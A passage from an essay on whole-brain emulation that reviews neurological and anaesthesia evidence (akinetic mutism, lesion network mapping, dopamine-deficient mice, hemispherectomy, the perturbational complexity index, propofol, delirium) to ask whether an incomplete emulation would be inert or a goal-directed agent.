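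Such patients tend to stay in the same place all day without speaking, according to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*. Their thoughts seem to stop too. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* lists a subjective "mental emptiness" among the symptoms and reports that some patients have no other cognitive impairment. The effect of prompting wears off, and follow-up studies have found little long-term recovery.

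The damage usually affects both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select and launch actions. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* reports that in most cases it includes the inner part of the globus pallidus. The two globi pallidi, one on each side, together make up well under 1% of the brain, so an emulation that was more than 99% complete could lack the parts it needs to begin anything.

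Other people who lack initiative do have goals. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients who know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but cannot get started. An observer who saw only that an emulation was inactive could not tell which problem it had.

*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises a mechanism that Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois proposed. The basal ganglia normally amplify the signal that selects one thought or action over its competitors, and pass it on to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. After the damage, no option's signal becomes strong enough to be selected. The patient can still react emotionally to a reward, but the reward no longer triggers the behaviour needed to get it.

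A 2008 experiment by Liane Schmidt and colleagues fits this account. They asked 13 people with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handgrip. When the researchers told the patients how hard to squeeze, they did about as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. When a harder squeeze would earn more money, they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones. Yet larger sums affected how much their skin sweated, a sign of emotional arousal, as much as in the comparison group, so the patients evidently registered what the money was worth.

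### Do these lesions share a network?

Damage to different parts of the brain can cause akinetic mutism. In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* (2018), Darby, Joutsa and colleagues collected 28 published cases of akinetic mutism or its milder form, abulia. The lesions affected the globus pallidus in 29% of cases, the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) in 25%, the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) in 21%, the caudate (like the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia) in 18% and the brainstem in 11%.

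The researchers then looked for something these places have in common, using a method called lesion network mapping. From brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest, they identified regions whose activity tended to rise and fall with that of each lesion site. All 28 sites were connected in this way to the anterior cingulate. The connection was stronger than it was for 25 lesions that had caused weakness on one side of the body, which leaves people unable to move properly but still wanting to.

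If Darby and colleagues are right, damage to any of several regions could disable the same system, perhaps because a distant lesion disturbs the anterior cingulate or because initiative depends on the whole network. Even a perfect copy of the cortex would then need several small, deep structures before it could start any action.

But the method itself is now in dispute. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that it amounts to a very simple sum. Let *C* be a table with one row for each brain region, listing how strongly its activity correlates with that of every other region. For each of *S* patients, the method looks up the row *C*(*s*) for the damaged region, and then adds the rows together:

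map = C(1) + C(2) + … + C(S)

If the lesions are widely scattered, this total resembles the sum of all the rows in the table, which is the same for every disease. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, the two sums already correlate above 0.62. The anterior cingulate is also among the most common regions in published maps, whatever the condition.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues tested this on another set of lesions from the same 2018 study, in people who felt that someone else was moving one of their limbs. When they shuffled the lesions randomly around the brain, the resulting maps typically correlated at 0.75 with the original. For akinetic mutism, their evidence is mainly that the published map looks much like those for migraine, addiction and several other conditions.

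In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard replied that researchers can deal with the overlap by comparing one condition's lesions with those of others, as the 2018 study did. Fox helped to develop the method and was one of Darby's co-authors. Van den Heuvel disagrees with their reply. The 2018 study's comparison is fairly weak, because lesions that cause weakness on one side probably cluster along the pathway that controls movement. Almost any scattered set of lesions might look more connected to the anterior cingulate than those lesions do.

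A stricter version of the method gives mixed results. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved the lesions to random places 10,000 times and checked which brain regions were connected to more of the real lesions than chance would explain. The networks for amnesia, stuttering and visual problems passed, but the one for migraine did not. Akinetic mutism was not among the ten conditions they tested, so it is unknown whether its network would pass this test.

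The disputed sum doesn't affect the basic observation that the anterior cingulate cortex can be intact in a person who starts nothing, since about four in five of the lesions were outside it. Anatomical studies also make a shared circuit plausible. In 1986 Garrett Alexander, Mahlon DeLong and Peter Strick drew on such studies to describe a loop that runs from the anterior cingulate through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back.

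### Mice that starve beside their food

A missing neurotransmitter can also reduce initiative. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine. The mice moved little and starved to death with tasty food in front of them. They ate if given L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that restoring dopamine to 10% of its normal level in the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, was enough for normal feeding.

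*Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) tested whether these mice could work for food. Pressing a lever under a pair of blinking lights delivered a pellet, while pressing another lever switched everything off for 20 seconds. Mice on L-dopa learned to prefer the useful lever as well as normal mice did. Mice without dopamine would not do the task, so the researchers gave some of them caffeine, which gets such mice moving and eating. The mice given caffeine still showed no preference, and they were slower to collect the pellets they earned.

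The researchers then used a virus to restore dopamine production only in the neurons that supply the upper part of the striatum. The mice learned normally and worked as hard as other mice when the number of presses required rose, eventually to 300 for six pellets. Robinson and colleagues conclude that mice without dopamine lack the motivation to obtain rewards. Such mice can still learn some things, including which arm of a maze contains food.

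The mice are less inert than this suggests. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) observed them three days after their last dose, when they had almost no dopamine left. The mice still became active when the lights went out, and they went to their food about as often as normal mice, although they ate less. The food was a soft gel because these mice have trouble with hard pellets. Some of the starvation may therefore come from difficulty eating rather than a lack of desire to eat.

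Fujita and colleagues also gave the mice haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Normal mice ate nothing during the three-hour observation, but the mice without dopamine kept eating, perhaps because their brains had developed other ways to start actions. An emulation of an ordinary animal built without dopamine would have had no chance to develop such alternatives, so it would probably resemble the normal mouse on haloperidol more than the mouse that grew up without dopamine.

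Some people with akinetic mutism recover on drugs that replace or imitate dopamine. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Case report*, describe a 19-year-old who developed the condition after surgeons fitted a tube to drain fluid from his brain. Levodopa improved his symptoms dramatically, and his brain's energy use rose again. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* reports that levodopa generally seems not to help, while drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors do. Levodopa presumably works only where enough of the machinery that makes and releases dopamine survives. Even the receptor drugs may fail if the damage has destroyed the receptors in the anterior cingulate.

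The most famous recoveries happened in 1969, when Oliver Sacks gave levodopa to people who had been almost motionless for decades after an epidemic of encephalitis. Many began to walk and talk, though most later developed serious side effects. Their abilities had survived the inactivity. An emulation that does nothing might also have hidden abilities, and a single chemical adjustment might be enough to release them.

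### High scores and an unmanageable life

Pursuing a goal requires planning as well as initiative. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient called EVR, who had been a successful accountant. Surgeons had removed a tumour and much of the lower and inner part of both his frontal lobes. Afterwards he scored average or well above average on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could not hold a job. He went bankrupt after going into business with a man of doubtful reputation, and two marriages ended in divorce.

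EVR also found small decisions very hard. He might spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing menus and seating plans and driving past each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still not choose. His knowledge seemed intact. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him social problems in the laboratory in 1991, he could think of ways to reach a goal and predict their consequences as well as other people could. He apparently lacked something that makes one option feel good enough to settle on.

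In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess published results from a test they had devised for this sort of trouble. They sent people to a London shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, being at a particular place 15 minutes after the start, and finding several facts to write on a postcard. The rules included spending as little as possible and entering a shop only to buy something. Each errand was easy, but the participants had to decide for themselves what to do next.

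Three patients with frontal injuries did badly on this test and on an indoor one that set six simple tasks and allowed too little time to finish them. They tended to spend too long on one task. All three had scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two had done well on other tests meant to detect frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients had formed the right intentions but did not reactivate them later, when nothing in front of them served as a reminder.

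Simple reminders can help. In 2002 Tom Manly and colleagues asked ten people with brain injuries to divide 15 minutes among several hotel office jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading a leaflet. Occasional tones reminded them to think about what they were doing. With the tones, they did about as well as healthy people who heard no tones. The tones didn't indicate which job to do next, so the patients must have kept the plan and needed only a prompt to return to it.

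An emulation with this defect could be useful, and perhaps dangerous, if someone connected it to a program that interrupted it regularly. The same program would probably not have helped EVR, who kept thinking about where to eat and still could not decide.

### Rats that keep pressing

Lesions in rats can remove goal-directed control but spare habits, a difference that outcome devaluation measures. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson damaged the prelimbic cortex, on the inner surface of the rat's frontal lobe. The rats still learned to press levers for food, but they kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted, and they did not adjust when food began to arrive just as often without a press.

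The striatum contains separate regions for the two kinds of control. In 2005 Henry Yin and colleagues found that damage to the rear of its inner part made rats insensitive to devaluation, whether they made the lesion before or after training. A year earlier, they had found that rats with damage to the outer part still took account of the food's value after long training, when healthy rats press out of habit.

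The timing of the damage also matters. Sean Ostlund and Balleine reported in 2005 that lesions to the prelimbic cortex prevented rats from learning goal-directed actions, but did not disrupt them if the rats had already learned them. So an emulation without this region might still pursue goals in ways its original had learned before the scan, but form only habits when it faced something new. An emulation without the inner striatum would probably rely entirely on habit from the start.

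An observer could easily mistake these rats for goal-directed agents, because they are active, learn, and earn food efficiently until its value changes. Similarly, someone who tested an emulation only on tasks it had been rewarded for might conclude that it was planning when it was repeating what had worked.

### Living with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one side of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called hemispherectomy. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) studied six adults who had undergone this operation. The table gives their scores on two parts of an intelligence test, for which the population average is 100.

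| Age at surgery | Side removed | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Right | 91 | 72 |
| 4 years | Right | 109 | 95 |
| 6 years | Left | 101 | 95 |
| 7 years | Right | 105 | 74 |
| 8 years | Left | 109 | 89 |
| 11 years | Right | 118 | 86 |

The verbal scores are remarkable, especially for the two people who had lost the left side of the brain, which handles most language in most people. The perceptual scores are lower, averaging about 85. People who have had the operation usually also have a weak arm and leg on one side and cannot see half of their visual field.

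The six people also had surprisingly normal patterns of brain activity. Within networks of regions that work together in healthy people, such as those for attention or vision, activity rose and fell together just as strongly in the remaining hemisphere. Activity in different networks was more closely linked than usual, and for four of the six this link was stronger than in 95% of a comparison group of 1,482 people. Kliemann and colleagues think the stronger links may help the remaining hemisphere compensate, but six people are too few to test this.

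These are also unusually successful cases. Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections* quotes a team member describing them as people with "optimal outcomes". Ahsan Moosa and colleagues followed up 115 children who had had the operation and reported in 2013 that 83% could walk without help and 70% had satisfactory speech, but only 42% could read satisfactorily.

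A good recovery may not depend on being injured in childhood. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a man who lost the use of almost a whole hemisphere to a stroke in adulthood and was functioning well six years later. The networks in his remaining hemisphere were more closely linked than usual. But this is one case, and he too had years to recover.

Losing half the brain can do less damage than losing two small structures deep inside it, because most brain structures come in pairs. After a hemispherectomy, a person still has one globus pallidus, one anterior cingulate and one of nearly everything else. Auto-activation deficit, a loss of self-initiated thought and action, usually follows damage to the same structure on both sides.

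An emulation could therefore often survive random scan failures. If each structure had a 10% chance of being unusable, independently of the others, both members of a given pair would be unusable in only 1% of emulations. If an agent needed at least one member from each of ten pairs, about 10% of emulations would fail for this reason. But if the builders decide that they can do without the globus pallidus, or have no good model of its cells, every emulation will lack both members of that pair.

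### Animals without a cortex

Some animals remain active without a cortex. In 1892 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported on a dog that had lived for 18 months after he removed nearly all of its cerebral hemispheres. It walked, slept and woke, and ate food that touched its snout. In 1976 Lars-Magnus Bjursten and colleagues described cats that had lost their cortex to surgery as kittens. The cats fed and groomed themselves, found their way by sight and touch, and cared for young. Two learned to use visual cues to choose the correct arm of a maze.

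Rats also walk, eat, groom and play without a cortex, although they are clumsy with food and poor at building nests. In 1981, Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw found similar impairments in rats that had lost the cortex in infancy and rats that had lost it as adults, even though the rest of the brain might be expected to adapt better after an early loss.

These animals are coherent but weak agents. They look for food and can find it from different starting points, which is more than a person with auto-activation deficit does unprompted. They would probably fail a devaluation test with a lever, since rats fail it after damage to the prelimbic cortex alone. Initiative seems to depend heavily on older parts of the brain, so an emulation of only those parts might be more active than an emulation of only the cortex.

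Humans rely on the cortex much more than cats do. Adults who lose most cortical function are usually left in a vegetative state, in which they may open their eyes but do nothing purposeful. The older parts of a human brain might therefore make a much less competent agent than those of a cat.

### If the cortex comes first

Some people who think about emulation worry that researchers will get a human cortex working long before the rest of the brain. The cortex has a fairly similar layered structure throughout, so a method that works for one patch might work for most of the others, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small clusters of cells with specialised jobs, including control of hunger, fear and attachment. Builders can also test whether a cortex solves puzzles more easily than they can test whether an emulation gets angry at the right times.

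Such a copy might have human intelligence without the systems that make people care about one another. Steven Byrnes similarly distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn, including the cortex and striatum, from a smaller part that steers them by supplying drives and rewards. If the steering part is missing, the original person's kindness is much less reassuring. But this worry also assumes that the cortex would act at all without it.

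A cortex entirely on its own probably would not be a coherent goal-directed agent. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients in whom surgeons had disconnected one hemisphere from the rest of the brain but left it in place with its blood supply. The isolated hemisphere kept its usual networks, with regions for attention, hearing and vision still active together, but its blood flow was 37% of the healthy average in one patient and 76% in the other. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that isolated cortex in ten children produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the children were awake.

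Even an isolated cortex with human wiring and normal-looking networks may therefore be in a state closer to sleep than to thought. Builders would presumably notice this and add the missing input, perhaps with a simplified thalamus and a constant signal to replace the chemicals that keep the brain awake. The result might resemble a person with auto-activation deficit, who can answer questions and solve problems but isn't inclined to do anything else.

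A program could then supply the prompts automatically. It might ask the cortex what to do next, carry out the answer, describe what happened and ask again. Laplane's patients suggest that this could produce intelligent behaviour for a while, and Manly's experiment suggests that it could keep the behaviour organised. The program would also have to select which of the cortex's suggestions to pursue. Without a substitute for the tissue EVR was missing, the cortex might go on comparing options indefinitely.

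Alternatively, the builders could attach a simple reward signal, since an artificial one can guide an animal's behavior well. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues steered rats by remote control, using pulses to the whisker area of the cortex as cues to turn left or right and pulses to a reward pathway to reward them for obeying. The rats climbed ladders, crossed ledges and entered brightly lit open spaces that they would normally avoid.

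But Talwar's rats had complete brains, including the dopamine neurons and basal ganglia that turn the prospect of reward into action. The people in Schmidt's handgrip experiment lacked a working link between reward and action, and money did not make them try harder. An emulated cortex would act on an attached drive only if the builders had also reproduced the circuits that connect drives to behaviour. Even then, the preferences an adult's cortex has learned over a lifetime would also influence what it did.

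A crude repair could make such an emulation active in a distorted way. In a 2010 study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of those who took drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors had problems with compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating, compared with 7% of the others. The study does not prove that the drugs were responsible, though doctors have often seen such problems fade after reducing the dose. People with these compulsions can be persistent and inventive in getting what they want.

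A cortex-first emulation would therefore most likely be inert at first, or act only when prompted. It becomes more worrying once its builders have copied or replaced the basal ganglia and are choosing the reward signal. They would have a strong reason to do this, since an emulation that never starts anything is not very useful.

### How far an emulation would resemble a patient

Most of these patients grew up with a whole brain and lost part of it later. They are still a useful comparison, because an emulation of a healthy adult would have the same history. Its cortex would have developed while connected to working basal ganglia and a working hypothalamus, and it would contain whatever they had helped it learn. The adults who had surgery in early childhood are a poorer comparison, because their remaining hemisphere developed without the other one.

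Patients can also recover over time. In 1977 Laplane and colleagues described three people from whom surgeons had removed the supplementary motor area, a part of the frontal lobe next to the anterior cingulate. At first they hardly moved or spoke, but within weeks they regained most of their abilities. An emulation with a missing region would start out like these patients just after the operation, and would stay that way if its synapses were frozen.

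The patients in medical journals are not a random sample either. EVR became famous because of the contrast between his test scores and his life, and a patient who had lost both intelligence and judgement would have attracted less attention. Doctors also cannot study the patients who die. Published cases therefore show that a particular combination of losses is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur.

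Most importantly, the rest of a patient's brain usually works. A patient whose stroke destroys both globi pallidi can still reason when prompted because billions of other neurons keep the right settings, connections and chemistry. An early emulation might lack the same structures and also have settings its builders misjudged everywhere else. Diseases that damage much of the brain, such as Alzheimer's, usually end up impairing memory, reasoning and initiative together. Highly intelligent emulations with only one defect may therefore be much rarer than the best-known patients suggest, at least until builders can get nearly everything else right.

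## Disturbed brain states: anaesthesia and delirium

A person under general anaesthesia still has every brain region and connection, but the drug changes how neurons throughout the brain respond. An emulation with a perfect connectome and the wrong chemistry might be in a similar condition. Anaesthetists put people into this state every day and bring them out again, so there is much more evidence about it than about rare lesions.

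### What happens as the dose rises

The review *General Anesthesia* describes propofol as the anaesthetic whose effects on the brains of healthy people and other primates have been most widely studied. Propofol attaches to receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. GABA briefly opens a channel in the receiving cell, which makes the cell less likely to fire. Propofol keeps the channel open longer, so each inhibitory signal lasts longer and has more effect.

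At low doses of an anaesthetic, people become slow and drowsy. A slightly higher dose can make them briefly livelier. In a 2010 review, Emery Brown, Ralph Lydic and Nicholas Schiff describe this "paradoxical excitation" as a mixture of euphoria or distress, incoherent speech, and purposeless or defensive movements. One explanation is that propofol first quietens some neurons that normally inhibit others.

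At higher doses people stop responding, to some stimuli sooner than others. In 2013 Patrick Purdon and colleagues slowly raised the dose in ten volunteers who were pressing buttons in response to sounds. The volunteers stopped responding to clicks before they stopped responding to words. At still higher doses, people don't respond even to pain, and large, slow waves dominate the brain's electrical activity. If the dose keeps rising, short bursts of activity alternate with near-silence, a pattern called burst suppression, until the silence becomes continuous.

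An emulation whose inhibition lasts too long might therefore be sluggish, restless, unresponsive or silent, depending on the size of the error. The restless stage looks most like the distorted agent that some people fear, but movements during it rarely achieve anything.

### What keeps working after people stop responding

Much of the cortex stays active in people who no longer respond. In 2012 Laura Lewis and colleagues reported recordings from three people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains when they received the anaesthetic propofol. The patients lost consciousness within seconds of the sudden start of slow waves of electrical activity, fewer than one a second. Neurons within 4 millimetres of one another kept the same precise relative timing as when the patients were awake, and sometimes fired at waking rates. But the neurons fired only during a limited part of each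 wave, and distant areas reached that part at different times, so when one area was ready to send a signal, another was often unable to receive it.

Sensory areas keep working relatively well under anaesthesia. *General Anesthesia* reports that propofol disrupts connections in basic sensory networks less than it disrupts long-distance communication. In 2007 Matthew Davis and colleagues found that speech still activated the temporal lobes of sedated volunteers more than noise did. However, sentences with ambiguous words no longer produced the extra activity they produce in awake people working out the meaning.

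Such a brain still has all its long fibres but, like an emulation that had lost them, it might look healthy to someone who tested it one small patch at a time.

### How complicated is the brain's response to a pulse?

Researchers can test long-distance communication by disturbing one part of the cortex and recording what happens elsewhere. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced a numerical measure based on this test, the perturbational complexity index (PCI).

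Researchers use a magnetic coil held against the head to produce a brief electric current in a patch of cortex. They repeat the pulse many times, record the response with electrodes on the scalp, and average the recordings. From the average they estimate when and where the pulse changed the cortex's activity during the next 300 milliseconds. They put the result in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if activity at that place and moment was larger than chance would explain, and 0 otherwise.

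A compression program then counts the distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the table. If *c* is that count, *L* is the number of entries and *p* is the share of ones, then

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H),  H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Dividing by *H* adjusts for the number of ones, so a large table of random entries would score about 1. The score is low if the response stays near the coil, because most of the table is then zeros. It is also low if the response spreads everywhere but looks the same in each area, because the program can describe one row and repeat it. The score is high only if the pulse reaches many areas that respond in different ways.

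Casali and colleagues analysed 208 recording sessions from 52 people.

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Half-sedated with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Unconscious with propofol | 0.13–0.30 |
| Unconscious with xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Dreamless sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
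| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |

The waking and unconscious ranges do not overlap. The half-sedated volunteers, who responded only when someone prodded them or called their names loudly or repeatedly, fell in between. Most groups were small. The propofol, xenon, midazolam and vegetative groups had six people each, and only two people had locked-in syndrome. But *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) checked the index in 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) also found much simpler responses in rats under propofol than in awake rats.

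The PCI would suit an emulation well, because its builders could stimulate any neuron and record all the others. A low score would count against agency, but a high score would be less informative, since one volunteer scored 0.46 while dreaming, when people do almost nothing. The PCI measures whether distant areas influence one another in varied ways, which may be unrelated to pursuing an outcome.

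### Does propofol make the cortex less stable?

In *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex*, Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues found that propofol, which strengthens inhibition, made cortical activity in two macaques settle more slowly after a disturbance. In the simplest feedback arithmetic, stronger inhibition lowers a network's gain and helps it settle faster. They recorded from about 250 electrodes in four areas of cortex while the monkeys lost and regained consciousness. For each 15 seconds of data, they fitted a model that predicted the next moment of activity from the recent past, and used it to calculate how quickly disturbances would die away.

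Under propofol, disturbances took nearly twice as long to die away as they did when the monkeys were awake. This fits the monkeys' responses to a tone followed by a puff of air, which came one second after the tone began. When the monkeys were awake, brain activity returned to normal before the puff, but when they were unconscious, it had not yet recovered from the tone. "Less stable" here means slower to recover, not runaway firing as in a seizure.

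A delay in inhibition could explain why more inhibition slows recovery. In the two-population model with excitation of 5 and inhibition of 4.5, disturbances shrink to about a third of their size in 40 milliseconds when excitatory neurons respond over 20 milliseconds and inhibitory neurons over 4. If the inhibitory neurons respond over 4.4 milliseconds instead, the same reduction takes 73 milliseconds. A 10% longer lag therefore nearly doubles the recovery time with the same connection strengths. Propofol lengthens inhibitory signals, which might have this kind of effect, though real cortex is much more complicated.

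Eisen and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which extra inhibition can destabilise a network. In their simulations of randomly wired networks, stronger inhibitory connections reduced stability and weaker ones increased it. The comparison with cortex is limited, since weakening inhibition in real cortex tends to cause seizures.

Other researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, found that propofol made activity in the human cortex more stable. When Eisen and colleagues tested the general type of model used in such earlier work, it predicted their recordings less well than assuming that nothing would change from one millisecond to the next. That is a fairly strong reason to prefer the newer result, but their recordings come from only two animals. *Comprehensive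 profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* complicates the picture further by reporting that activity in five species, from nematodes to humans, had shorter natural timescales under anaesthesia. Much of that evidence comes from brain scans, which are too slow to show responses lasting a fraction of a second.

A follow-up, *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics*, found slower recovery under ketamine and dexmedetomidine as well. Trafton explains in *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* that dexmedetomidine blocks the release of norepinephrine, a neuromodulator involved in alertness, so of these drugs it may best approximate the condition of an emulation that lacks a neuromodulator. People on moderate doses look asleep but often wake and follow instructions when spoken to, then drift off again.

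### Patients who squeeze a hand on request

Some patients who appear unconscious can still follow a command. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they could not respond even if they were awake. In the isolated forearm technique, an anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the drug, to keep the drug out of that hand, and someone then asks the patient to squeeze.

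Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tried this with 260 adults at six hospitals, just after doctors had put a breathing tube into each patient's windpipe. Twelve patients, or 4.6%, squeezed on command, and five of them squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

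A later study of 338 adults aged 18 to 40 found that 37 (11%) responded to commands during general anaesthesia. University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) reports that nobody remembered the commands, though one person remembered the surgery. The researchers also read out nonsense sentences. Thirteen patients responded to a command but not to nonsense, while four responded only to nonsense. So some patients evidently understood the request, but a squeeze doesn't always show understanding.

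These patients could have used the free hand to get attention. Yet *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* reports that patients in such studies consistently make no unprompted movements that seem meant to alert the staff. In this respect they resemble people with auto-activation deficit, who can do what someone asks but start almost nothing themselves. Even when every brain structure is intact, a small global change in how neurons respond may be enough to remove initiative but not comprehension.

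### Why undoing an error may not undo its effect

People usually stop responding at a higher concentration of anaesthetic than the one at which they start again. Suppose someone stops at 3 units and starts again at 2. At 2.5 units they could be awake or unresponsive, depending on which state they were in before.

Some of this lag occurs because the drug takes time to enter and leave the brain. But *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness* found that drug movement did not fully explain the lag in flies and mice. Mutations in single genes that affect sleep could increase the lag or remove it. The paper calls the brain's resistance to changing state "neural inertia".

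The evidence in humans is less direct. *Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic state* describes work by Warnaby and colleagues in which slow waves persisted as people woke, even when very little anaesthetic remained. *The Inert Brain* argues that neural inertia may be much the same as the grogginess people feel after ordinary sleep.

A network with two steady states could behave this way. If an emulation had settled into the wrong one, its builders might correct the faulty setting exactly and see no change. They might have to overcorrect for a while, or restart the emulation from a more active state. Neither would be difficult on a computer once they understood the problem.

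### Waking monkeys while the drug still flows

Stimulating the thalamus can also restore some waking behaviour while the anaesthetic is still being given. Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, placed electrodes in the thalamus of two macaques. They kept each monkey under steady anaesthesia with propofol or isoflurane for at least two hours, then stimulated the thalamus electrically. During successful stimulation, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, and made full reaching movements with their arms. Wake-like patterns of communication also returned between areas at the front and back of the cortex.

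The effect depended on the location and frequency of the stimulation. Stimulation worked best at the centre of the central lateral nucleus, which is only 3 to 4 millimetres long. At effective sites, 50 pulses a second reliably roused the monkeys, while 2, 10 and 200 did not. The researchers compared 55 effective stimulations at 50 pulses a second with 171 ineffective ones, but they had deliberately tried different depths, so these figures are not a success rate.

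When the current stopped, the monkeys went "right back into an unconscious state", according to a team member quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Researchers wake monkeys by stimulating 'engine' of consciousness in brain*. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) also reversed signs of unconsciousness in macaques by stimulating the thalamus (*Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*).

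This is evidence that an inert brain can still have most of what it needs to act. But nobody tested whether the monkeys were reaching for anything or could have performed a task. The effect of stimulating the thalamus also depends on the rate. *Thalamus and consciousness* describes experiments in which fast stimulation of the same nucleus roused animals and slow stimulation stopped them in the middle of what they were doing. And wakefulness doesn't always require the thalamus. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* reports that cats that had lost nearly all of it were awake and moving within three days.

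### Ketamine, agitation and delirium

Ketamine blocks one of the main receptors through which neurons excite one another. At anaesthetic doses people lie still, often with their eyes open, and don't respond to pain. But in 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues anaesthetised six volunteers with ketamine, and all six later described vivid, dream-like experiences. Their PCI stayed close to waking levels while they were under. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* found that, in recordings from one macaque, propofol cut the rate of large bursts of activity about tenfold while ketamine reduced it only slightly. An emulation in this condition might have rich internal activity and still do nothing.

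Some people become confused or agitated as ketamine wears off. According to the drug's American label, such reactions occur in about 12% of patients, range from pleasant dreams to irrational behaviour, and usually last no more than a few hours.

Other anaesthetics can also leave people disturbed for a while. In 2010 Finn Radtke and colleagues reported on 1,868 adults waking from anaesthesia, of whom 5.0% were agitated and 3.2% were unusually unresponsive. Another study that year, which used a different definition, found agitation in 21% of 2,000 adults. These patients may thrash, shout or pull at their tubes, but most settle within minutes.

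Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness, often caused by an infection, an operation or a drug. It comes and goes, and can last for days. People with the hyperactive form are restless and sometimes combative, while those with the hypoactive form are quiet and slow. Josh Peterson and colleagues monitored 614 people in intensive care and reported in 2006 that, among those with delirium, 43.5% had only the hypoactive form, 1.6% had only the hyperactive form, and 54.9% switched between the two. Purely hyperactive delirium was therefore rare, although these patients were very ill and many were taking sedatives.

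### Do people in these states pursue plans?

People with delirium often try to achieve things. They pull out drips, climb over bed rails and try to go home, and someone whom a nurse has guided back to bed may try again a few minutes later. But they have trouble with anything that takes several steps. In one common test for delirium in intensive care, a nurse reads out ten letters and the patient squeezes the nurse's hand at each A. More than two mistakes count as a failure of attention. Someone who cannot follow that instruction for 30 seconds is unlikely to manage all the steps needed to leave the hospital.

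Delirious patients can hold an aim for much longer than they can follow a plan. A patient who believes the staff are poisoning the food may refuse it all day, because the belief returns whenever food arrives. An emulation in a similar state could be stubborn, and dangerous to anyone nearby, even if it couldn't carry out a long plan.

Some altered states allow more organised behaviour. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill that also strengthens the effect of GABA, occasionally causes people to cook or drive while not fully awake, and they remember nothing afterwards. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration added its strongest warning to zolpidem and two similar drugs after identifying 66 cases of serious injury or death from such behaviour over 26 years. Drivers must constantly correct their course by sight, but driving is also a practised routine, and people driving in this state often crash.

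The best example of flexible behaviour in a badly disturbed brain comes from resuscitation. Chest compressions supply only a fraction of normal blood flow, but this is occasionally enough to wake the patient while the heart is still not beating effectively. In *An exploration of UK paramedics’ experiences of cardiopulmonary resuscitation-induced consciousness*, paramedics mention purposeful arm movements 20 times and patients resisting 40 times.

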